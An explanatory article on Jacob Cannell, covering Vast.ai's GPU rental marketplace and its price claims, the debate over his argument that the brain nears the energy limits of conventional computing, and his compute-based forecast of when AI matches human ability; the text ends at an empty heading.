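# Jacob Cannell: the Vast.ai GPU marketplace and his writing on brains, AI timelines and alignment

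## Who is Jacob Cannell, and how does Vast.ai make computing cheaper?

Jacob (Jake) Cannell is the chief executive of Vast.ai, a California company that runs an online market where owners of graphics processing units (GPUs) rent out their machines by the hour. A GPU is a chip that carries out thousands of simple calculations at the same time. Manufacturers first sold GPUs for video games, and most AI models now train and run on them. Cannell came to the business as a GPU programmer and machine-learning engineer, according to the company's *Press Kit*.

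Cannell also writes about AI, under the name jacob_cannell, on LessWrong, a forum whose members discuss reasoning and the future of AI. He posted there from about 2010 to 2015 and came back around 2021. Much of this writing concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work, and alignment, the problem of making an AI act on the values or interests of the people it affects. He often argues in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. His three best-known claims are that the human brain is close to the physical limits of conventional computing, that the amount of computation used in training predicts when AGI arrives, and that developers can grow and test altruistic AI inside closed simulated worlds. Vast.ai's *Jobs* page points applicants to two of these essays, and its press material credits Cannell with predicting the success of scaling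 years early.

### The company

Vast.ai gives its founding year as 2016 in its press kit and as 2018 on its about page, *Vast.ai Team*. Cannell probably started the company in 2016 and opened the marketplace in 2018. ProductLed, a consultancy that profiled the business, also puts the launch in 2018, and the company now claims eight years of operating data, which implies the same year. Mok's October 2024 Observer article, *Amid an A.I. Chip Shortage, the GPU Rental Market Is Booming*, gives a launch date of 2017, which matches neither year.

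The company calls Jacob Cannell "founder" in some places and "co-founder" in others, without naming a second founder. Travis Cannell cannot be a co-founder, since he joined in 2022. A March 2026 podcast page gives Travis the title of chief executive, but the company's press, team and jobs pages give that title to Jacob, and the press and team pages list Travis as chief operating officer. The company's pages are the better authority on its job titles.

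Cannell told Mok that the first customers were mostly cryptocurrency miners. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, demand for GPUs exceeded supply, and people who could not get chips from the large clouds looked for other providers. By late 2024, more than half of the projects on Vast.ai were AI work. ProductLed attributes the most recent growth to inference, which means running a trained model to answer questions or make images. The company had about 44 staff at the time of that profile, and it owns none of the hardware it rents out.

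### How a rental works

To rent out GPUs, their owner, called the host, installs Vast.ai's software, sets an hourly price and lists the machine. The company estimates in its *GPU Hosting Earnings Calculator* that a first listing takes about 15 minutes. Some hosts are commercial data centres, and others are hobbyists with a single workstation, whom the company tries to recruit in *Turn Idle GPUs Into Revenue*. Cannell told Mok that some of the machines are in their owners' garages.

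Vast.ai then verifies the hardware and gives it a score, DLPerf, which estimates how fast it runs typical AI training jobs. The V100, a data-centre chip from 2017, scores about 21. The GTX 1080 Ti, a gaming card from the same year, scores about 10, so a renter can expect the V100 to finish a typical training job in roughly half the time.

The renter puts at least $5 into an account and searches the listings by chip, memory, price and availability. When the renter picks an offer, the software starts a container on the host's machine. A container packages a program with everything it needs, so that it runs on the host's computer much as it would on the renter's own. On its home page, *Rent GPUs*, the company advertises a wait of under five minutes and billing by the second. Storage and data transfer cost extra.

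Vast.ai's *Rental Types* describes three ways to pay. In an on-demand rental, the renter pays the host's fixed price and keeps the machine for as long as the job lasts. A reserved rental is an on-demand rental paid for in advance, with a discount of up to 50% depending on the length of the commitment. The deposit can only be used for that machine. According to the older documentation in *GPU Instances*, a renter who leaves early gets back the remaining balance minus the discount already received. If the machine fails to meet its service agreement and loses its verified status, the renter can withdraw the whole balance.

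The third way is an interruptible rental, which works as a running auction. Each renter names a bid, the highest bidder gets the machine, and an on-demand customer displaces all bidders. This saves 50 to 80%. When someone else bids more, the losing job stops and all its running processes are killed, so any data not yet saved to disk is lost. The company's *Instance Types* page calls this a pause because the files on disk survive and the job restarts automatically once its bid is again the highest, though the wait may be long. Renters therefore have their programs save progress often. Amazon's cloud, AWS, also sells interruptible machines, but at a market price rather than by direct bidding.

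Vast.ai does not make public how much of the renter's money it keeps. Until June 2024, the company deducted a fee from the host's earnings. It then cut that fee to zero and replaced it with what its *June 2024 Product Update* (2024) called an "internal surcharge model". Hosts now receive the price they list, and the renter may see a higher one. The company promised that renters' costs and hosts' net earnings would both stay the same, which implies that its own share did too. It advertises a "transparent commission" to hosts, who can see what a rental earns, but it does not state the size of the surcharge there or in the update.

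### The price of a hundred hours

Vast.ai describes its rentals as "~3-5X cheaper than current alternatives", an old claim that already appeared in the title of the *Vast.ai* thread on the forum of fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip common in AI training, is rented widely enough for a fair comparison. On 14 November 2026 overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices* recorded four offers on Vast.ai for the H100 SXM, the version for dense servers. The cheapest was $2.135 an hour and the typical price was $2.836. AWS charges $6.88 an hour for the same chip, according to Holori's *AWS p5.4xlarge Price* in April and Akash, a rival marketplace, in September. That rate evidently still held in November, because the bill in Rojas (2026), *A single idle cloud server racks up almost $4,000*, for an AWS server left unused over a long weekend, is close to the $3,963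 that eight H100s would cost at $6.88 an hour for 72 hours.

The table compares these prices with those of other providers. The figures for Lambda, Google and Azure come from Akash, and the RunPod figure comes from Vast.ai's own guide, *How Much Does It Cost to Rent a GPU in the Cloud?* (2026).

| Provider | H100, per hour | 100 hours | Multiple of Vast.ai's typical price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vast.ai, cheapest offer | $2.14 | $214 | 0.8 |
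| Vast.ai, typical offer | $2.84 | $284 | 1.0 |
| RunPod | $2.99 | $299 | 1.1 |
| Lambda | $3.99 | $399 | 1.4 |
| AWS | $6.88 | $688 | 2.4 |
| Google Cloud, eight-GPU server | $11.06 | $1,106 | 3.9 |
| Azure, eight-GPU server | $12.29 | $1,229 | 4.3 |

A person who needs one H100 for 100 hours saves about $400 by switching from AWS to Vast.ai, and pays a bit under half as much. That saving is large, but smaller than advertised. AWS charges 3.2 times as much as the cheapest of the four offers, which is just inside the advertised range. The Google and Azure prices support the company's claim better, but they are for servers with eight GPUs, which the customer has to rent together. Azure also rents out a single H100 of another version for $6.98 an hour, which is 2.5 times Vast.ai's typical price for that version.

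The claim fails against the smaller specialist clouds. RunPod costs only 5% more than a typical Vast.ai offer. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported an index of actual deals at such clouds in mid-October, which was slightly below Vast.ai's typical asking price a month later. Vast.ai's own price guide makes the company look better because it compares Vast.ai's cheapest current offer with its rivals' list prices, a method the guide discloses.

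The claim was closer to the truth not long ago, but the gap has since narrowed as AWS cut its price and the cheap end of the market became more expensive. AWS's 44% cut to its on-demand H100 price in June 2025 implies an earlier price of about $12.30 an hour. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, shows one-year H100 contracts rising from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. On Vast.ai the median was $1.93 in June 2026, according to gpu-cost.pages.dev's *NVIDIA H100 SXM rental price per hour*, which made AWS 3.6 times as expensive. The two trackers may not measure quite the same thing, and four offers are a small sample, so the exact multiple for November is unreliable, but the gap does seem to be shrinking.

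The saving is smaller for a company that commits to AWS for a year, which can pay as little as $4.33 an hour, or 1.5 times Vast.ai's price. A student whose model fits into the 24 gigabytes of memory on an RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020, can rent one on Vast.ai for about 20 cents an hour, or $20 for the 100 hours. The large clouds rent out only data-centre chips, so the student's saving may well be more than fivefold if the slower card is fast enough.

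### What the renter gives up

The cheaper machines are less predictable. In the fast.ai thread, one early customer said it took about four months to get a service running stably on rented machines. The customer could not tell from the listed specifications which hosts would work, and eventually wrote software to rate each machine and remember the bad ones. David Bader, a computer scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Mok that performance on shared machines can also vary, that the cost of moving data adds up, and that firms with strict security rules may not accept hardware they cannot control.

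Nanos, Nishball and Patel came to a similar view in *Vast.ai*, an independent review for ClusterMAX 2.0, SemiAnalysis's rating of GPU clouds. They gave the service Bronze, the lowest grade they still recommend. Their first test machine, in Czechia, worked, but they could only guess at its owner from the internet address. Vast.ai lets renters filter for data centres it has vetted and track them by number, but it does not reveal who runs them. The owner's identity matters because the owner of a machine can in principle read what runs on it. The reviewers also found reliability and performance unpredictable, and wrote that "users are rolling the dice on many qualities with every deployment".

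They also complained that they got only containers, never a whole machine, so they could not use Slurm or native Kubernetes, the standard programs for spreading one job over many computers. They concluded that the service suits individual developers and hobbyists.

Part of this assessment may be out of date or incomplete. The company now advertises dedicated clusters whose machines share InfiniBand, a fast network for large training jobs. Its press kit also lists an announcement of virtual machines, which give the renter more control than containers. The reviewers knew that clusters were available on request but could not try one, so their grade does not reflect how good the clusters are. The complaint about unnamed hosts does not depend on either product.

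### Whom the market serves

In 2026 Vast.ai reports more than 20,000 GPUs of at least 68 types, from over 350 hosts and more than 40 data centres. It also reports over 700,000 transactions a month and more than 25,000 monthly customers. Having more customers than GPUs, and roughly 28 transactions per customer each month, suggests many small, short jobs. The home page shows the logos of customers including Bosch, IBM and the AI company Cognition, but not how much they rent. Vast.ai calls itself the world's largest GPU marketplace, but whether it is depends on what is counted. Salad, a network of idle gaming computers, lists more than 60,000 consumer GPUs active each day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks*.

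Leading AI developers work on a much larger scale. Colossus, the cluster that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, already held about 200,000 GPUs in 2025, an order of magnitude more than all of Vast.ai's hosts together, and frontier clusters have grown since. How the chips are connected matters even more than their number. Training a large model requires very fast links, because thousands of GPUs must constantly exchange results. GPUs scattered over 40 data centres, many of them gaming cards, cannot replace such a cluster. Inference, or running a trained model, is easier to distribute because one machine or a small group can hold a whole model and answer requests independently. Vast.ai therefore makes computing cheaper for people who run models, adapt existing ones or train small ones, but does little for anyone who wants to build a rival to the largest models.

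### Should computing power be spread out?

Cannell's company presents its business as a matter of AI safety as well as price. It says it started from the thesis that "whoever controls compute controls AI", where compute means computing power, and that this control should stay distributed. The fear is that a few firms could own the machines everybody else depends on.

Researchers on AI governance often start from the same premise and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and colleagues, argues that chips are easier to govern than data and algorithms, which are easy to copy and hard to trace. Chips are physical, so governments can count them and withhold them from buyers. Large data centres are hard to hide, and very few companies make the most advanced chips. This concentration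 makes it easier for a government to find out who is training a dangerous model, or to stop them. If the same work could move to hundreds of small hosts, inspectors would have hundreds of sites to check. Sastry and colleagues concede part of the opposing worry, since they count the centralisation of power among the risks of governing compute badly.

At its present size, Vast.ai does little to settle this in either direction. The large training runs that most concern regulators do not fit on it. It also leaves the supply of chips as concentrated as before, because its hosts buy from Nvidia like everyone else, and Mok put Nvidia's share of the GPU market at about 90%. Although the machines are independently owned, every rental passes through one company, which handles the accounts and bills and could refuse a customer if a government told it to. That should reassure the governance side somewhat,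 though the company also takes payment in cryptocurrency, which can make customers harder to identify. For someone who shares Cannell's fear, one company's control over access is a weakness.

The disagreement would sharpen if dangerous work needed less hardware. Adapting an openly available model to a harmful purpose may take only a few GPUs for a few days, and a rule that covers only giant clusters would miss it with or without Vast.ai. If AGI could run on a handful of ordinary machines, a market like Vast.ai would matter a great deal, both to people who want power spread out and to people who want it monitored.

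## Is the human brain close to the physical limits of computing?

The human brain runs on 10 to 20 watts, about as much as an LED bulb. In his 2022 LessWrong essay *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell concluded that the brain is probably within about one order of magnitude of the energy limit for an irreversible computer of its size. Irreversible computers, which include all ordinary chips and brains, discard information and signal energy as they work. A smaller machine can use less energy because its wires are shorter, and Cannell put the brain a few orders of magnitude from the best that a machine of any size could achieve. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, had put the gap at about six orders of magnitude. If Cannell is right, hardware that matches the brain will have little room left to improve.

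### The cost of a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit of memory must release a minimum amount of heat. Before erasure, a memory cell may hold either 0 or 1; afterward it has only one possible state. Total disorder cannot decrease, so the disorder the cell loses must pass to its surroundings as heat. The minimum is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this Landauer limit is about 0.018 electronvolts, or 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Physicists first measured heat this small in 2012, using a tiny bead that flipped between two wells made by a laser (Johnston, *Wiping data will cost you energy*, 2012).

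Cannell uses 0.1 to 1 electronvolt per bit instead of the Landauer limit, kT ln 2, because thermal noise makes a bit with that little energy useless. Noise flips a bit of energy E with a probability of roughly e^(−E/kT), which is one half at the Landauer limit, making the bit's value random. At 0.1 electronvolts the probability is about 2%, which a machine could tolerate if it corrected its errors, and at 1 electronvolt it is about 10⁻¹⁷. Cannell's footnote gives 10⁻²⁵ for 1 electronvolt, but by the standard formula that would take about 1.5 electronvolts. This difference in energy is too small to matter here.

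### Two estimates of the minimum

The first estimate concerns wiring. Cannell treats a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, roughly the wavelength of an electron at these energies, and charges each tile the energy of one bit whenever a bit passes. For reliable signals this comes to about 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit per nanometre. The brain's nerve fibres have a total length of about a billion metres, or 10¹⁸ nanometres, and carry about 10 bits a second on average:

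10⁻¹⁹ joules × 10¹⁸ nanometres × 10 bits per second = 1 watt

With less reliable signals, the result is 0.1 watts. The model predicts that sending a bit one millimetre takes 10 to 100 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), which is about what the interconnect in real chips uses. Cannell took this match as good evidence for the model.

The other estimate concerns synapses, the junctions where one nerve cell acts on the next. The brain has roughly 200 trillion of them, and each is active about once every two seconds. That makes 10¹⁴ operations a second, or up to 10¹⁵ if each event does the work of several simple operations. Cannell compares a synaptic event to a multiplication of the incoming signal by the strength of the connection. The brain does this in analogue form, with an amount of electric charge standing for a number. Random variation in a count of N charge carriers is about √N,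 so telling apart the 256 values of an 8-bit number takes about 256², or 65,536, carriers. Cannell rounds this up to 100,000. At 0.1 electronvolts each, one multiplication costs 10,000 electronvolts, or 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules:

1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules × 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ per second = 0.16 to 1.6 watts

Cannell gives 0.1 to 1 watt, which is what the unrounded 65,536 carriers yield.

If wiring takes 1 watt, the minimum is between 1.1 and 2 watts. A 10-watt brain uses five to nine times as much, which is within the claimed order of magnitude. But if both estimates are at their low ends, the minimum is 0.2 watts and the brain uses 50 times as much.

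The 8-bit figure is also questionable, since measurements in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, suggest a mean of around 5 bits. Five bits need only 1,024 carriers, 64 times fewer than 8 bits. Cannell replies that the most precise synapses need so many carriers that they dominate the average, and that artificial networks need 5 to 8 bits per connection to learn well. If the lower figure is right, nearly all of the minimum comes from the wiring, so much of the argument depends on the wire model.

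### Why the brain is slow

Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, and their signals travel at up to 100 metres a second. Both figures are around a million times lower than in a computer chip. Cannell thinks this slowness is a sensible use of 10 watts. Power use rises in proportion to switching speed, so a brain-like machine that used 10 watts at 1,000 cycles a second would use 10 megawatts at a billion. A designer with only 10 watts can have a small, very fast memory or an enormous, slow one.

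Cannell prefers an enormous memory for a learning machine, because the machine has to store its experience. He estimates that a person takes in about 10¹⁵ bits in a lifetime, after compression, and that the synapses can hold about the same amount. He doubts that this is a coincidence, though both numbers are rough.

Synapses also store and compute in the same place, while a GPU keeps a model's connection strengths in separate memory about 3 centimetres away. By Cannell's figure for wire energy, fetching 10¹⁵ bits over that distance takes 3,000 joules, so a machine that does it 100 times a second would use 300 kilowatts. This point holds as long as wires in present chips use about that much energy, even if the figure is not a law of nature.

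### The thermodynamic reply

Cannell repeated his claim in an April 2023 post, "Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom". The LessWrong user DaemonicSigil replied with "The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation", which disputes his claims about how much energy a bit, a multiplication and a wire require.

DaemonicSigil wrote that a reliable bit does need a high energy barrier, but that a computer erasing the bit can in principle recover all of that energy except kT ln 2. Cannell answered that every conventional computer loses all of it, and that the loss falls to kT ln 2 only if the erasure takes unlimited time or fails half the time. DaemonicSigil then worked through the physics in another post, *time and energy costs to erase a bit*. Cannell objected that the calculation averaged over many bits, whereas a logic circuit has to reliably erase a particular bit at a particular moment.

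DaemonicSigil has the better case on the principle. David Wolpert, a physicist at the Santa Fe Institute, explained the distinction between logical and thermodynamic reversibility in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020). Erasing a bit is logically irreversible, since its earlier value can't be recovered, but a machine can still do it in a thermodynamically reversible way, without wasting energy beyond the Landauer limit. Ordinary chips don't erase bits this way, so Cannell's figure remains reasonable for them.

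The dispute over multiplication affects the estimates most. DaemonicSigil pointed out that physics doesn't require a machine to multiply in analogue form. Two 8-bit numbers contain 16 bits, and erasing them takes less than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with roughly 6,600 for Cannell's analogue version. A 10-watt brain spends 60,000 to 600,000 electronvolts per synaptic operation. That is 10 to 100 times the minimum by Cannell's figure, but 200,000 to 2 million times by DaemonicSigil's, which is about what Yudkowsky had estimated.

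Cannell called the 0.32-electronvolt figure "nonsense" because it leaves out the multiplier. An ordinary digital multiplier has thousands of switches, connected by wires, that erase intermediate results at every step. He is right that no conventional circuit could come near 0.32 electronvolts. But the figure is still a valid lower bound in principle, which is what a thermodynamic limit is.

Moving a bit requires no minimum amount of energy. DaemonicSigil's example was a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy. Cannell had already accepted this for light and superconductors. He considers light too bulky for the short connections inside a chip, because its wavelength is about 1,000 times that of the electrons, and superconductors impractical for the foreseeable future. DaemonicSigil replied that some superconductors already work at the temperature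 of liquid nitrogen, and that objections about practicality are no longer arguments from thermodynamics.

Another commenter complained that "thermodynamic limits" had become Cannell's shorthand for a much weaker statement. Cannell accepted this and wrote that he should "at least say 'limits for conventional computation'". He refers to conventional machines in his essay's final conclusion, but describes the limits as fundamental in its section on energy.

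### The prize and the wires

Later that month Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who admired the essay but could not judge its physics, announced a *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*. He promised to reward entries that advanced the technical debate, whether or not they were right. DaemonicSigil's first post had not convinced him, since Cannell's limits were not meant to apply to exotic machines. The contest drew more than a hundred comments, and the most damaging were about ordinary wires.

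In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who writes about AI safety, disputed Cannell's model, in which a bit passes from tile to tile and uses energy at each step. Byrnes replied that when the voltage at one end of a short metal wire in a chip rises, the voltage along the whole wire rises almost at once, so no energy is spent copying the bit from tile to tile.

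Most of the energy used to send a signal along a wire goes into charging the wire, and this energy grows with the square of the voltage. Byrnes estimates that 0.7 millivolts would be enough for a signal to stand out from the noise on a wire. Chips use about 500 millivolts because their transistors need that much to switch reliably, so their wires use about 500,000 times as much energy as sending the signal requires.

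Byrnes thinks the match between Cannell's model and real chips is a coincidence. Byrnes's own formula for the energy needed to charge a wire to 500 millivolts gives about 11 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, which also matches real chips. To avoid wasting energy this way, engineers would have to put a tiny voltage converter in front of every transistor or invent a switch that works at very low voltage. Byrnes thinks several such designs are physically sound but does not expect them in commercial chips soon.

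A commenter called spxtr offered commercial coaxial cable as a counterexample. If 1 watt of signal at 5 gigahertz enters 100 metres of the cable, 94 milliwatts come out and the rest becomes heat. The standard formula for the capacity of a noisy channel gives a limit of about 160 billion bits a second for such a cable. The loss is then about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, about 1/180 of the low end of Cannell's range.

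In a comment on Byrnes's post, Cannell called his use of the word "fundamental" regrettable. He said he had meant a trade-off, in which larger signals use less energy per bit but take up more space. A coaxial cable, for example, does not fit inside a chip. He still thinks it is significant that evolution and engineers arrived at similar energies per nanometre with very different materials. A simpler explanation may be that nerve membranes, like transistors, contain gates that need a certain voltage to open, so both systems have to charge their wires to that voltage.

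Cannell's own numbers are also evidence against a strict limit. He estimates that myelinated axons, the insulated fibres that carry fast signals, use about 5 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit per nanometre, which is a twentieth of his figure for reliable signals and half his figure for unreliable ones.

Gietelink Oldenziel announced the result in July 2023 in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*. Ege Erdil, DaemonicSigil and Byrnes received $150 each, and Cannell contributed part of the money. Erdil had pressed both sides to state exactly where they disagreed, and had suggested testing the bound on a real cable. Gietelink Oldenziel, who had once given a talk on Cannell's view, was now "much more skeptical" and thought the tile model was likely invalid. He described himself as a layman, so his change of mind is weaker evidence than the arguments that caused it. He still thought much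 of what Cannell wrote about design trade-offs was sensible.

### Heat

Cannell also argued that cooling keeps the brain from being much smaller. He calculated how hot it would get if it lost heat only by radiating as a black body. A brain emitting ten watts from a surface of 0.01 square metres would reach about 90°C, and one with a tenth of the radius and the same output would reach more than 1,100 kelvin.

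A commenter on DaemonicSigil's post objected that neither brains nor chips cool themselves like this. Both lose heat through contact with something cooler, such as blood or a metal heat sink. The commenter added that halving a machine's size halves the length of its wires, the power they use and the distance the heat has to travel. On those assumptions, the smaller machine might run no hotter. A colder coolant would also help, because the brain is at most about 2.5°C warmer than its blood, and liquid nitrogen would allow a difference about 100 times as large.

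Cannell replied that he had used the radiation formula only as a starting point, to show the temperature without active cooling, and that this was not one of his core claims. He also pointed out that shrinking a brain shortens its wires but does not reduce the heat from its synapses, so the heat through each square centimetre still rises. That seems right, but it is a weak constraint on machines, since by the essay's figures GPUs in 2021 already gave off almost 1,000 times as much heat per unit of surface as the brain.

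### Other physicists and newer numbers

In 2020, before Cannell wrote the essay, Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, consulted two physicists while estimating how much computing the brain does. One of them, Wolpert, said that ribosomes, which build proteins in cells, come within about two orders of magnitude of Landauer's bound. He expected neurons to do much worse, because they use very complicated machinery to send a single bit along an axon, but said he did not know.

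Jess Riedel, then at NTT Research, thought it very unlikely that the brain computes near the limit, according to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020*. He noted that biological systems sometimes use billions of molecules to convey about five bits. Both men were comparing the brain with kT ln 2 rather than with the best conventional machine, so they contradict the strong version of Cannell's claim more than the qualified one.

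Wolpert and Riedel disagreed about reversible computers, which avoid erasing information. Wolpert thinks that clearing such a machine for its next task cancels the energy savings. Riedel thinks the savings are real, because most interesting computations produce far more intermediate data than input and output. Cannell leaves these machines out of his limit because almost nobody is building them, but that is little evidence about the more distant future.

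Recent theory casts doubt on the synapse estimate as well. *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks* (2025) finds that there is no minimum amount of work a physical network must do to compute an answer if it settles slowly enough, while storing each learned parameter takes a few kT. Landauer's bound does not directly apply to continuous analogue computation. A brain has to answer quickly, so this result does not give its true minimum, but it does show that 65,536 carriers at 0.1 electronvolts each is the energy needed for one way of multiplying rather than a general physical limit.

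*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) appears to support Cannell by putting the brain's computing at only 1.26 times the Landauer limit, but it assumes about 6 × 10¹⁸ high-precision operations a second, thousands of times Cannell's count. With his count, the same method would put the brain at thousands of times the limit.

Actual chips offer a better test. *More than MACs* (2025) estimates that the brain performs 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations a second per watt. Most of the 170 AI chips in its survey fall below the lower figure, but some that use 4-bit or 8-bit numbers reach or pass it. This is compatible with Cannell's claim, which allows a conventional chip to beat the brain by about a factor of ten. A chip that performed several hundred trillion operations a second per watt, including the energy used to fetch data from memory, would be strong evidence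 against it.

Such counts have a weakness that better chips will not fix. One commenter argued after the prize that the number of synaptic operations does not measure useful thinking, because the brain could perform far more of them than a task requires, even if each used as little energy as possible.

### Physics, engineering and mistakes

The Landauer limit and the need for a high energy barrier around a reliable bit are physics, but deriving a minimum energy for conventional machines from them takes engineering judgement. The derivation assumes that chips will keep dissipating the energy of each bit, that computing with light, superconductors or reversible logic will stay impractical, and that 8-bit analogue multiplication is the right comparison for a synapse. These assumptions are reasonable for the next several years of chip-making, but much less safe for a period in which AI systems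 design the hardware.

The nanometre tile is not a valid limit on wires, and the black-body temperatures are almost irrelevant to a cooled machine. Without the wiring estimate, Cannell's minimum falls to between 0.1 and 1 watt, and a 10-watt brain uses 10 to 100 times that. So the brain may well be within two orders of magnitude of what conventional hardware can do, though nobody has shown this. It is far from the limits that physics sets on computing in general, probably by at least five orders of magnitude.

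## Does computing power tell us when AI will match people, and how fast it will pass them?

Cannell thinks intelligence depends mostly on how much computation goes into training a general learning system. If so, the computation a brain performs while it grows up is a rough guide to how much a machine will need.

### A general learner

*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015) contrasts two accounts of the mind. Evolved modularity, which the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby made popular, holds that evolution gave the brain many specialised programs, such as one for recognising faces and another for choosing a mate. Cannell's alternative is that the brain is a universal learning machine, which starts with very little knowledge and learns almost all its abilities. In his account, genes supply the learning rules, the reward system, a rough layout and a few simple circuits.

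His best evidence was an experiment from 2000, in which researchers rerouted nerves from ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. That region developed features typical of visual cortex and began to process sight, though less well than the usual region. Similarly, some blind people use their visual cortex to find their way by listening to echoes. Cannell also pointed to deep learning, in which simple rules train large artificial networks on GPUs. He concluded that AGI could arrive around the time developers could train networks with as much computing power as the brain.

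The essay appeared five years before OpenAI's language model GPT-3 showed how much scale could achieve. Cannell was right on the main point, that one general training method, applied to ever larger networks, would produce abilities that many researchers had expected to design separately. He was less accurate about how this would happen, as he expected designs close to the brain's, trained in virtual worlds, and did not single out text prediction. The roboticist Hans Moravec had reasoned in a similar way in 1988, when he compared the brain's computing power with the trend in computers and predicted AGI for about 2028.

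In the comments on *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, one reader asked why the same regions do the same jobs in nearly everyone if the cortex is so general. Cannell answered that location may explain much of this, since the region nearest the input from the eyes becomes the visual one. The reader also objected that deep learning needed far more examples than people do. That is still a good objection, since Cannell himself estimated in 2023 that GPT-3 trained on about 50 human lifetimes of data and GPT-4 perhaps on 1,000. The success of scaling therefore shows that a general learner can acquire many human abilities, but it is weaker evidence that the brain learns them with so little built in.

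### Counting operations

In October 2022 Cannell turned this view into a forecast, using a short formula:

P = CT

C is the number of operations a system performs in each step, T is the number of steps in its training, and P is its total training compute. He proposed that the best systems become more capable as P rises, provided they learn efficiently and have enough memory for their data. He counted an animal's training as the time until it matures, and a person's as about 30 years.

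The human figure starts from about 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second. These are "sparse", meaning that a synapse works only when a signal arrives. An ordinary network on a GPU is "dense" and computes every connection at every step, so Cannell multiplied by 100 to get the equivalent number of GPU operations:

10¹⁴ × 100 × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁵ operations

The animal figures contain the same factor, because he counted every synapse as working 100 times a second. The last column below removes it.

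| System | Training compute (operations) | Without the factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 10¹¹ | 10⁹ |
| Honey bee | 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁵ |
| AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Raven | 2 × 10²² | 2 × 10²⁰ |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ | 3 × 10²³ |
| Human | 10²⁵ | 10²³ |

GPT-3 had about 3% of a human's training with the factor, and three times as much as a human without it. Without the factor, then, GPT-3 should have matched people in 2020, which it plainly did not. The factor is a sensible estimate of how much computing it takes to imitate a brain on a GPU. But nobody has measured how much useful learning a synaptic operation does compared with a GPU operation, so the formula is more reliable for comparing animals with each other than with machines. In 2023 Cannell himself gave a range of 10²³ to 10²⁵ for the brain.

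The formula has trouble with some animals too. The long-finned pilot whale has about twice as many cortical neurons as a person, so the formula ranks it near us even after accounting for its faster development. Cannell attributes the gap between this ranking and the whale's actual abilities to its poor opportunities for using tools and to humans' ability to pass on knowledge through language. Both explanations are plausible, but neither is in the formula. Comparing machines with animals also takes a good deal of judgement. For example, he placed VPT, a program that plays the video game Minecraft, between a cat and a raven.

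Compute alone is not enough to produce ability. Cannell's full table includes Ethereum cryptocurrency mining, which used 5,000 times the human total but involved no learning. He called P a constraint on ability, and thought competition would push both evolution and companies to use it well.

### The forecast and the record

Cannell extended the trend in training runs and predicted AI roughly as capable as a human between 2026 and 2032. After allowing for ways the trend might fail, he put the chance of AGI by 2032 at 75%. He thought a human-sized training run would take less than 1,000 GPU-years on Nvidia's then forthcoming H100. At Vast.ai's typical price in November 2026, 1,000 GPU-years on the H100 cost about $25 million.

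His method resembles the "lifetime anchor" in an earlier forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* explains that this anchor bases the training requirement on the computation a human performs during childhood. Cotra also gave weight to five other anchors, including the computation performed by all of evolution. Other forecasters have expected training to require much more than a lifetime's computation. A commenter on *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* interpreted the framework's most likely requirement as about 10³⁵ operations, ten orders of magnitude above GPT-4, and thought four orders above was more reasonable.

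GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 10²⁵ operations to train. A training run had therefore reached Cannell's human figure about three years before his window opened, but without producing AGI. Cannell wrote soon afterward that GPT-4 knew far more than any one person but still lacked much of an expert's ability to reason about new problems. He also pointed out that GPUs move data to and from memory much more slowly than they calculate. Measured by this movement of data, GPT-4's training was at least an order of magnitude smaller than a brain's.

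*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) relays company statements that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with no more than 10²⁶ operations, and many with considerably fewer. According to a reply there, the largest models may have used more. Developers have therefore been training models at around or somewhat above Cannell's human level for more than three years.

AI can now do some difficult technical work alone, but it still needs too much help to match the full range of human intellectual work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had an openly available model attack six versions of the Firefox browser, and it built working exploits without help for about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). But at Google DeepMind, where AI writes most of the production code, about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or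 contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026).

The lower end of Cannell's window has arrived without AGI, but six years remain, and a 75% chance by 2032 now looks reasonable, perhaps even cautious. Progress so far fits Cannell's view much better than the view that useful general systems would need 10³⁵ operations. But abilities have kept improving well after compute passed 10²⁵ operations, so the record does not confirm that figure as the threshold.

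Cannell had allowed for this in 2022, when he doubted that AGI would come from simply scaling existing models and thought it might need new algorithms. Most of those models were already transformers, the network design behind GPT-3. Developers have since added a long stage of training in which models learn by trial and error to work through a problem before answering. This partly supports his view, although developers do not seem to have needed to abandon the transformer.

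### Money and chips

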